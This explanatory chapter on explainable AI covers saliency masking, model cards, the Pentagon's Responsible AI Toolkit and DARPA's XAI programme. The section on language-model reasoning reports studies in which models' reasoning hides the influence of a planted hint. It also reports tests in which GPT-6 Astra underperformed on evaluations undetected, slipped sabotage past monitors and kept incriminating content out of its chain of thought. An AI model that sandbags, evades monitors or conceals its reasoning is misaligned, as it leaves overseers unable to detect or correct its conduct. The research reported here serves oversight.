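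Detectors report several objects with positions, so the software must also compare the detections in each covered image with the original detection. checkmaite's *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to running saliency tools inside a framework for testing image models, shows this for a person near the edge of a photograph. With 200 masks the map is blurred, while with 1,000 the face, arms and a foot are distinct. Objects that are small relative to the image, such as vehicles in aerial photographs, need more masks, and the time rises in proportion to the number of masks. If a detector took a twentieth of a second per image, 1,000 masks would take 50 seconds, and 10,000 images would take nearly six days. The tutorial advises testers to choose a few important images, such as those where the model went wrong.

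Testers must also choose a colour for the covered areas. If a model detects white objects on a dark background, black patches may blend in and change little, while white patches may look like the object. The tutorial recommends the average grey of the dataset. The tutorial's pixel scores run from −1 to 1, where zero means covering the pixel made no difference and a negative value means the pixel made the detection less likely.

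A developer who can see inside the network can instead compute the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score S would change for a tiny change in each pixel. This takes less computation than masking, about one run forwards through the network and one backwards. Masking is still useful to outside testers. XAITK, the open-source toolkit behind the tutorial, focuses on methods that treat the model as a black box because testers and evaluators often have no access to a system's internals.

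### The stated reasoning of language models

Large language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to produce it at length. The model generates a chain of thought in the same way as any other text, so it may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like an ideal explanation in plain English.

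Researchers test for this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad examination set and 198 in graduate-level science. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. Three of the hints attributed the option to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and to a fake answer key in the question's metadata. Two presented it as the answer the automatic grader expected or as one somebody had found by breaking into the answer database. The sixth moved the wrong option to position A.

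In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, one of the five written hints changed a model's answer to the hinted option. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning depended on the hint, rather than merely mentioning it, in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with no clear relation to their size. It also varied with the hint, at 79.4 per cent for the break-in hint and 35.5 per cent for the supposed earlier conversation.

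Those figures depend heavily on the grader. A second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, so about one in six of the answers counted as influenced still came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. The two graders differed most on the professor hint, with rates of 53.9 per cent for the first and 97.3 per cent for the second, probably because a model can mention the professor and then write as though it had worked out the answer unaided. Young did not check either grader against human judgments. An answer can also change to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

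Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. With a cruder keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked the models to select one answer, and a short answer leaves little room for sources. Either way, an organisation that stores only final answers would lose most of the evidence.

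Reasoning models seem to improve on their predecessors. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The two studies used different hints and grading, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence about the model.

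*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is partly reasonable, because a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find real grounds for it, which would then help produce the answer. But all the hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong options, so if a model's reasoning omitted the hint and argued for the option on its merits, a reader would have had no warning that a hint had led the model to a wrong answer.

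Overseers may not need fully faithful reasoning. A monitor, whether a person or another model, reads the reasoning to catch misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. It does not need a complete account of the computation as long as the misconduct appears in the text. Researchers call this property monitorability. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model's monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed model card called the decrease "substantial".

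OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes get sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stressed that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors. The results therefore do not show how often the model behaves this way in use. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

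Design changes may make a model's written reasoning even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send data through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it produces any text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

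### Finding concepts inside a network

Researchers can also look for meaning in the numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to detect one concept, such as "truck", which researchers must choose in advance. Dictionary methods break the numbers down into thousands of recurring patterns without such guidance, but they require a lot of computation, and somebody then has to work out what each pattern represents. Finding a pattern does not show that the network uses it, so researchers change the pattern and check whether the output changes accordingly.

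In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which does both on the company's Claude models. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and each of its layers reads and updates that list. The last version of the list determines the next word. The researchers wanted to read the earlier versions. For each layer ℓ they computed

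J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t is h_ℓ,t. The fraction measures how a small change to it would alter the final list at the same position or a later one, t′, and E is the average of this effect over positions and 1,000 sample texts. The researchers then multiplied a layer's numbers by J_ℓ and passed the result through the model's last step, which turns numbers into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of the words that those numbers generally make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. They named the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for such a table of effects.

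In one test, the model completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but ranked high in the lens in the middle layers. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers measured how strongly the numbers pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6".

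The researchers repeated the exercise on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the direction for "ant" might contain a trace of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer rather than change the reasoning. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

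Another experiment shows why the swap is necessary. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four tasks it was given. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Because the lens showed "Spanish" in every task, an auditor who relied on the reading alone would have wrongly concluded that the continuation depended on it.

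The same method provides some evidence about written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest lens directions while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. They interpret this to mean that the written steps carry intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If they are right, a chain of thought helps the model solve such problems, though it may not be a complete record of the model's reasoning.

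The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it captures at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones. Swaps failed in 30 to 46 per cent of trials on the 50 prompts, and more often in a broader test, where 76 of 192 succeeded at normal strength. Outsiders cannot repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, although lens readings for some open models are public. The method is therefore most useful to developers and any auditors they give access to.

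### Faithfulness as the common test

Each of these explanations is a claim about the model, and a tester can check most of them by changing something and running the model again.

| Explanation | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | This rule decided the case | Read the rule, which is the model |
| LIME formula | The model behaves like this near this case | Compare the formula with the model on fresh altered copies |
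| Shapley values | Each fact moved the score by this much on average | Recompute with more samples and a different substitute for missing facts |
| Counterfactual | This change would alter the decision | Run the model on the changed case |
| Saliency map | These pixels raised the score | Cover them and see whether the score falls |
| Stated reasoning | These steps led to the answer | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning admits to it |
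| Internal concept | The model uses this concept here | Swap the concept and see whether the answer follows |

Petsiuk and colleagues explain why evaluating a saliency map by comparing it with human judgment can mislead. If a model recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and is marked down for missing the car. They proposed two tests that need no human judgment. The deletion test removes pixels in the map's order of importance and tracks the model's score, which should fall quickly if the map is accurate. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and the score should rise quickly.

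On one standard network, RISE scored best on both tests. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internals. Its insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. This advantage may be partly because RISE builds its maps by covering pixels, and the tests score maps by covering and uncovering them. Covering pixels can also create false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon.

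In the best-known check on saliency maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. It reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

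Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a popular variant that produces much crisper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and neither did those made by combining it with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues found these maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any learning. For two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after most of the network had become random, although the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original. An analyst who judged any of these maps by eye could easily have mistaken an outline of the object for an explanation of the decision.

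*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified those verdicts by showing that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew where a correct map should point. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. This does not show that guided backpropagation is suitable for general use, but it does show that a method can fail on one dataset and pass on another. Testers should therefore run the check on images like those the system will process in service.

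Researchers have since extended the tests to object detectors, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), and still apply them to new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier and took the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that they highlight the parts of the image the model uses. The test can expose a map that does not depend on the network, but it cannot establish that much, because a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the picture. Similarity was also higher on one of the paper's two measures than on the other. A buyer who asks a supplier to prove that its heat maps pass the 2018 checks should therefore specify the images, the measure and the threshold in advance.

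## Explaining a system through documents, training and records

Somebody has to test the vehicle detector in haze, record how often it misses trucks and make sure the analyst knows that rate, which a heat map cannot show. NIST counts documents as explanations, and British defence policy counts both documents and training, so this work falls under explainable AI even though it involves no explanation algorithm.

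### Model cards, data cards and stated limits

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019, and *MetaGAI* (2026) summarises its contents as the model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A data card, or datasheet, describes where the training data came from, how people collected it and how well it represents the cases the model will be used on.

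Developers usually write both the data card and the model card, because they hold the data and the test results, but they may not know how a military unit or a bank branch will use the model. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes templates for both cards. Its *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* includes a table showing which project role supplies which fields of the data card.

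An engineer reading a data card might notice that nearly every truck in the training images stood on tarmac. The engineer would still have to experiment on the detector to find out whether it relies on the tarmac.

For an operator, the most useful part of a model card is the statement of intended use and known limits. Developers can write the intended use before they build anything, but they discover most limits by testing. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects recommendations from military, legal, technical and civil-society experts. One is to identify a system's known and potential limits during procurement and testing, along with the circumstances in which people expect to use it. The project did not test whether the recommendations work.

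### A card for the vehicle detector

An invented one-page card for the detector might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Marking possible vehicles in daylight aerial images, for an analyst to check |
| Training regions | Temperate farmland and desert; nearly all vehicles on roads or tarmac |
| Clear weather | Missed the vehicle in 90 of 1,500 images (6%); false alarms in 2% of empty images |
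| Haze | Missed the vehicle in 12 of 40 images (30%); false alarms in 5% of empty images |
| Snow | Not tested |
| Unfit for | Night images; telling military from civilian vehicles; confirming that an area is empty |

Suppose a unit takes 1,000 images of a district, and 20 of them contain a vehicle. In clear weather, the detector will mark about 19 of those 20 and raise about 20 false alarms among the other 980, so roughly half its marks will be correct. In haze, it will mark 14 of the 20 and raise 49 false alarms, so fewer than one mark in four will be correct. The card cannot provide the figure of 20 in 1,000 because it depends on the district. In a district with fewer vehicles, a larger share of the marks would be false.

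The 30 per cent miss rate in haze comes from only 40 images. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18 to 45 per cent. Readers could not see this uncertainty if the card gave the percentage without the number of images.

A heat map, unlike the card, can help the analyst judge a particular mark. If the map highlights the tarmac instead of the marked shape, the analyst has a reason to doubt that mark. But the detector doesn't mark the six vehicles it misses in haze, so the analyst has no detection to request a map for. A commander can also read the card before the flight and decide not to rely on a survey flown in haze to declare a road clear.

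Testers can use the two together. Kitware, a US software company, maintains the XAITK saliency tools for CDAO, along with a second toolkit that alters images to imitate the effects of particular sensors. Testers could use the altered images to add rows to a card for conditions nobody has flown in, provided the card marks those rows as simulated. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes plans to draw saliency maps for failures found in such tests, which might help engineers find out why a row shows poor performance.

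### Logs, reviews and a named person

A card describes a model's general performance, whereas a log records what happened on a given day. The system's software writes most of the log, including the time, the input, the model version, the output and what the operator did next. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls for project teams to set up audits of the whole system, its components (sensors, data, model and infrastructure) and its users, and to decide beforehand how they will trace the causes of failures.

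Auditing the components separately matters because the model may not have caused the error. If the detector missed a convoy, the log might show that the camera was out of focus or that an operator had raised the score required to mark an object. If neither had happened, an engineer could investigate the model with the masking methods described earlier, but only if the log included the image and identified the exact model version.

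In an after-action review, the people who used a system go over a mission using its record, as captains did after an exercise in the Army's training game. Users of the detector would compare its marks with what was on the ground. Experts in Nadibaidze's project wanted users and developers to keep exchanging such findings after deployment, and wanted armed forces to adapt or retire systems that perform badly.

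The findings can be used to correct the card. Suppose later missions in haze add 60 images of vehicles, and the detector missed the vehicle in 27 of them. Together with the original tests, that makes 39 misses in 100 images, so the haze row should change to 39 per cent, with a plausible range of about 30 to 49. This figure may still be too low, because a unit learns of a miss only if somebody finds the vehicle by other means.

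A named person can explain why they acted on the output, which neither the log nor the card covers. A sergeant who approved a report can describe what she saw in the image and what she knew about how well the detector had performed in that weather. She cannot explain how the detector reached its result, and if nobody showed her the card, she may be able to say little more than that the system marked it. A loan officer who signs refusals is in the same position.

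Organisations need to settle who this person is before anything goes wrong, especially when they buy a system from an outside supplier. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* asks whether the buyer and the supplier have agreed who is responsible and who is accountable in each scenario. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that Representative Don Bacon complained at a congressional hearing in May 2025 of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" in the Pentagon. Some policies, including the British defence directive JSP 936, require records of this kind.

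### Training operators

An analyst who has read that the detector misses 30 per cent of vehicles in haze may still not recognise the kind of haze that causes it to miss them. Instructors can show her a set of hazy images, let her decide when to rely on the detector, and then reveal what it missed. She learns when to doubt the detector, but not whether a particular detection is correct, and the training cannot cover failures that nobody has found yet.

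Nadibaidze treats this kind of foresight as part of human control. In her project's definition, people exercise agency over a system if they can understand and reasonably foresee its functions and effects in context, decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect its use. An operator who can override the detector but cannot anticipate its failures does not meet this definition. Some of the experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which people trust a system enough to use it but make the final decision themselves. They also wanted displays that show users when a system is not working as planned, since training alone may not help a tired analyst notice.

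Analysts' training also goes out of date when the detector changes. If the supplier retrains the detector on hazy images, it may miss fewer vehicles in haze and more in some other condition, and analysts will keep doubting it in the wrong places until they are trained again. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members need to understand the limits of AI systems and recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine. He warned that a staff shortage at the office responsible for this work could make it harder to spread such knowledge.

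### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO's Responsible AI Division develops the Responsible AI Toolkit, which brings most of these practices together. A project team uses a website to answer questions about its system, from first design to use in the field, and exports the answers as a file. CDAO describes the Toolkit as a self-evaluation resource for programme managers, developers, buyers, lawyers and end users. The questions on acquisition cover documentation requirements, access for people who audit the model, and whether the team and its supplier have budgeted for cards. Because teams assess themselves, a completed file is evidence that somebody considered the questions, but not that the answers are correct.

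CDAO calls the Toolkit a "Minimum Viable Product", a software term for an early version with only essential features, and plans to keep updating it. Its name also varies, with "Responsible" on the page that introduces the Toolkit and "Reliable" on CDAO's website for the tool itself.

Its funding is also unclear. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of the defence budget, shows that the budget line supporting the Toolkit and the card templates had $9.3 million in 2025, and that the department requested nothing for 2026. It also mentions consolidating and realigning the money and still lists trials of the Toolkit among the aims for 2026, so the department may have moved the funding to another budget line rather than cancelled it.

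The policy around the Toolkit changed in January 2026, when the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, adopted a strategy for faster use of AI. The strategy's section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as quoted by Defense One (2026). The strategy calls for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This need not affect the "unfit for" row on a model card, which records what the model does badly rather than what its supplier permits. The detector would miss vehicles in haze whatever its licence allowed. But an official in a hurry could easily treat the row, like a usage policy, as a restriction to remove.

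CDAO's page does not say how many programmes use the Toolkit. The nearest evidence on practice is a summer 2025 GAO survey that asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said their project had no requirements matching the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that the 10 cases cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 cases by February 2026, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

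The tenets come from a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. By February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing, although CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

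### How complete civilian cards are

The main civilian counterpart is the model card that developers publish on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, but judged their quality and structure "highly uneven".

Developers tend to fill in the technical fields of model cards and neglect the ones an operator needs. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which inspected cards by hand, found that 91 per cent of models lacked complete information on their uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found sample code in 17, but material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12. The 2026 result looks better partly because a card counted if it covered any one of those subjects.

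An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its developers have disclosed about it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports on 97,940 of these lists, which the researchers generated from Hugging Face pages and scored for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100. The required fields were always filled in, but the fields drawn from model cards were much less complete. A developer who fills in only the required fields can therefore publish a valid record that omits the model's limits.

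These figures measure what developers wrote, and there is much less evidence on whether anyone reads it. *Learning From the Best* found that models with longer cards tend to be more popular, but this may be because well-funded teams produce both better-known models and longer cards. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak correlation between how complete a model's card is and how well the model performs. Format may also matter, since *MetaGAI* cites research from 2022 in which interactive cards helped users better understand a model's behaviour.

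NIST is working towards a common format for public-facing AI documentation. In July 2026 it published the first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a "zero draft", or starting text, for a standard. Developers can try the templates, but there is no settled standard yet.

### Whether documentation is explanation

A sceptic could object that engineers have always written manuals and kept logs, and that calling them "explainable AI" lets a supplier claim the label without explaining anything. The objection is clearly right for refused loan applicants and for engineers repairing the detector, who need reasons rather than error rates.

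Operators and commanders more often need to know when a system fails, one of the questions on Gunning and Aha's list, than how it calculates its output. A commander choosing between a drone survey and a foot patrol on a hazy morning needs the detector's miss rate in haze. Even a perfect account of the detector's calculations would not give her that figure, and she would not have time to read it.

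A card also differs from an ordinary software manual, which largely reports what programmers chose. Testers had to discover the detector's 30 per cent miss rate in haze by experiment, because nobody chose it, and a card that reports such discoveries gives readers new knowledge of how the model behaves. The objection does apply to a card that lists the model's design and sample code but omits the conditions in which the model fails.

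## DARPA's explainable AI programme and what followed it

DARPA, which funds long-range research for the US armed forces, ran its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain themselves and to test the explanations on people. DARPA wanted users to be able to tell from these explanations when a system was likely to fail, as a commander can from a vehicle detector's model card.

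### An analyst and an operator

DARPA began planning the programme in 2015. The managers' retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), describes a decade of rapid progress in machine learning, widespread press speculation about superintelligence, and a few early methods for explaining trained models. The agency surveyed researchers for a year and issued its call for proposals in August 2016. David Gunning, who had earlier managed the DARPA programme behind Apple's Siri, ran the new one until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

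Gunning (2016) presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* at a briefing for applicants on 11 August 2016. He described the intended user as an intelligence analyst or the operator of an autonomous system, not the engineer who built the system, and asked applicants to work on one or both of two problems.

In the data analytics problem, a system searches large collections of images, video and text for events of interest, and an analyst decides which of its finds to report. These systems raise many false alarms, and their accuracy can change as the data change. In the autonomy problem, software learns by trial and error to fly missions in a drone simulator. It explains its behaviour in a review after the mission, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Gunning wanted the software to explain high-level decisions, such as why the drone changed its route, rather than how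 it moved its control surfaces. In both problems, a person makes a decision after seeing the explanation, so researchers can check whether that decision was good.

The plan allowed for three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would alter a deep network so that it learned features people could name, or train a second network to generate explanations for it. "Interpretable models" would be readable by design, like the bank's rule list, but able to handle harder tasks. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished black box and fitting a readable approximation to its behaviour, as LIME does. A second network may produce plausible reasons that do not match the first network's decision, a risk Lipton described. Gunning and Aha suggest adapting image-captioning methods to generate the explanations, and acknowledge that the second network would not explicitly identify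 the features the original one used.

Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would have cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year. Three teams worked on both the autonomy and data analytics problems, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

The teams' approaches varied widely. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts, so that its software could report that an object was a bicycle because it had wheels and handlebars. Charles River Analytics, a research company, systematically added and removed concepts inside a network, measured the effect on the output, and turned the results into a causal model and a narrative for the user. At Oregon State University, programmers wrote most of an agent's program by hand and left certain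 choices for a network to learn. This confined the opaque part of the agent to a known set of decisions, which the team then tried to explain.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory, a government body independent of the developers, evaluated the results.

### Measuring an explanation by its effect on people

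DARPA's evaluation relied on experiments with users, though Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. They list five measures. *Goodness* is how well an explanation meets criteria that researchers set beforehand. *Satisfaction* is the user's own rating of how complete, useful and accurate the explanation is. For the user's *mental model*, researchers test whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do in a new situation, such as a truck parked on grass. *Task performance* is how well the user does the job, and *appropriate trust and reliance* is whether the user knows when to accept the system's advice and when to reject it.

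Gunning's 2016 list had a measure called correctability in place of goodness. It was marked as "extra credit" and assessed whether users could find and correct the system's errors. Removing it left no separate measure for the last of DARPA's six user questions, "How do I correct an error?"

The psychology team connected the measures in a model in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model can improve performance, and experience with the system can turn initial trust or mistrust into appropriate trust. Any of these steps can fail. An analyst may be fully satisfied with a false explanation, so a high satisfaction score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

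Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. The table applies them to the vehicle detector, with invented results.

| Condition | What analysts receive | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Marks from the best existing detector, which offers no explanations | 78% |
| Without explanation | Marks from the new detector | 74% |
| Partial explanation | The new detector's marks and a heat map | 79% |
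| With explanation | The new detector's marks, a heat map and a written reason | 80% |

A supplier who compared the new detector only with the same detector without explanations could claim an improvement of six percentage points, but a unit that already had the best existing detector would gain only two. Results from the partial condition suggest that the heat map provides most of the benefit and the written reason adds little.

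Detecting such small differences also requires many participants. To distinguish 80 per cent from 78 per cent at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need about 3,200 independent decisions in each condition. With 200 decisions in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of two points in either direction.

### Who took part

According to Gunning and colleagues, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so, about 85 per cent of the total, were unsupervised, and many of them took part through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

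This gave the teams enough participants, but few online workers resemble the analyst DARPA had in mind. In his briefing, Gunning had planned for "surrogate users" from the start. Tests on members of the public can show whether a heat map helps people predict a program's answer to a question about a photograph. It is less clear whether the same heat map would help an analyst with ten years' experience, who already has her own ways of spotting a false alarm and may be short of time.

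The quality of the studies was also a concern. Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory led the development of an explanation scoring system, which the evaluators used in the programme's final year. Despite its name, it scores the design of a user study, not the explanation. Evaluators assess the task, the subject area, the explanations and how the system presents them, the choice of users, the hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A study could score highly even if it found that explanations made no difference, while a design flaw, such as a task that did not require the explanation, could lead to a poor score however strong the result.

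### Berkeley's driving systems and other experiments

Gunning and colleagues single out work at the University of California, Berkeley, on systems that take advice as well as give explanations. The Berkeley team wanted people to be able to correct a self-driving system in words, as a passenger might warn a driver.

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes an early version of such a system. A network receives video of the road and predicts a steering angle and a speed. It has an attention mechanism, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the picture contributes to the prediction. When someone enters the advice "pedestrians are in crosswalk", the network can shift its attention towards the pedestrians and adjust the controls. The researchers also trained it to attend to important objects without advice. For training and testing, they built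 a dataset of more than 5,600 video clips with written advice, totalling over 32 hours. They found that taking advice improved the network's performance.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, moved the advice into training. Their system learns to summarise in words what it sees and to predict a suitable response. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021), in *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars*, found that a system trained with human advice matched or outperformed earlier systems in both predicting the controls and generating explanations. They tested the systems on driving videos that people had annotated with explanations.

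Those comparisons concern the system's output, but the managers were most interested in its users. Berkeley found that a system's ability to take advice increased users' trust beyond the effect of explanations, a result the managers call "intriguing". People may well prefer a system they can correct, but the programme's measure was appropriate trust. A general increase in trust meets that measure only if users previously trusted the system less than it deserved. A passenger whose car has followed one instruction might become too confident that it will follow the next.

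A team at Rutgers University explained models by choosing examples from their training data. Its method, Bayesian teaching, uses a model of how people learn to find the few examples most likely to lead a person to the same inference as the system. Suppose the vehicle detector relies on tarmac. The software would show an analyst two trucks on roads and two empty car parks that the detector wrongly marked, which would point her to the tarmac. Four pictures of trucks on roads might leave her thinking that the detector recognises trucks. Gunning and Aha report that such examples helped people reason more accurately about a model when the images were unfamiliar, and judge when to trust its predictions when the image categories were familiar. They give no figures for the size of either effect.

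The programme also partly funded RISE, the masking method described earlier. Petsiuk and colleagues tested its heat maps without users, so their results cannot show whether the maps help analysts make better decisions, which Gunning and Aha wanted to know.

### What the managers gave up

The psychology team originally agreed to summarise existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check that model against the developers' results. The model was supposed to predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. If it had worked, a developer could have compared ten heat map designs on a computer and tested only the best one on analysts. Gunning and colleagues concede that the computational model "proved to be a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which identify what researchers should measure but do not predict the results. Developers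 therefore still have to run a user study for each new kind of explanation.

DARPA also dropped its plan for common test problems. In 2016 Gunning had asked applicants to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and suggested that the best problems might grow into an open international competition. Teams were to choose their own problems in the first phase, which would last 18 months, and then all work on problems set by the evaluator in the second, which would last 30. The managers later decided that exploring many approaches across many subjects would be more valuable.

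Their reason is understandable, since a method that explains a drone's route may not help someone searching a video archive. But the change made it much harder to compare the teams. If one team's narratives help people predict an Atari game and another's heat maps help people answer questions about photographs, the two results don't show which method an analyst should use for trucks. Gunning and colleagues don't estimate how much explanations helped people across the programme's studies as a whole.

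The managers also conclude that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They give the example of a doctor who has to explain the same diagnosis to another doctor, a patient and a medical review board. They think systems that automatically adjust explanations to each user are still a long way off. Teams that combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction did best, but the managers observe that researchers often have to be pushed to work outside their own discipline.

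### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA assumed that there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's 2016 slides already included the graph that he and Aha later used to describe it. DARPA wanted a portfolio of methods at different points on that graph, so that buyers could choose a more explainable deep network or a more accurate readable model, depending on whether they needed accuracy or explanations.

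Cynthia Rudin disputed the assumption in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and criticised DARPA's graph in particular. She argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when researchers have prepared the data properly and the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A rule list that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

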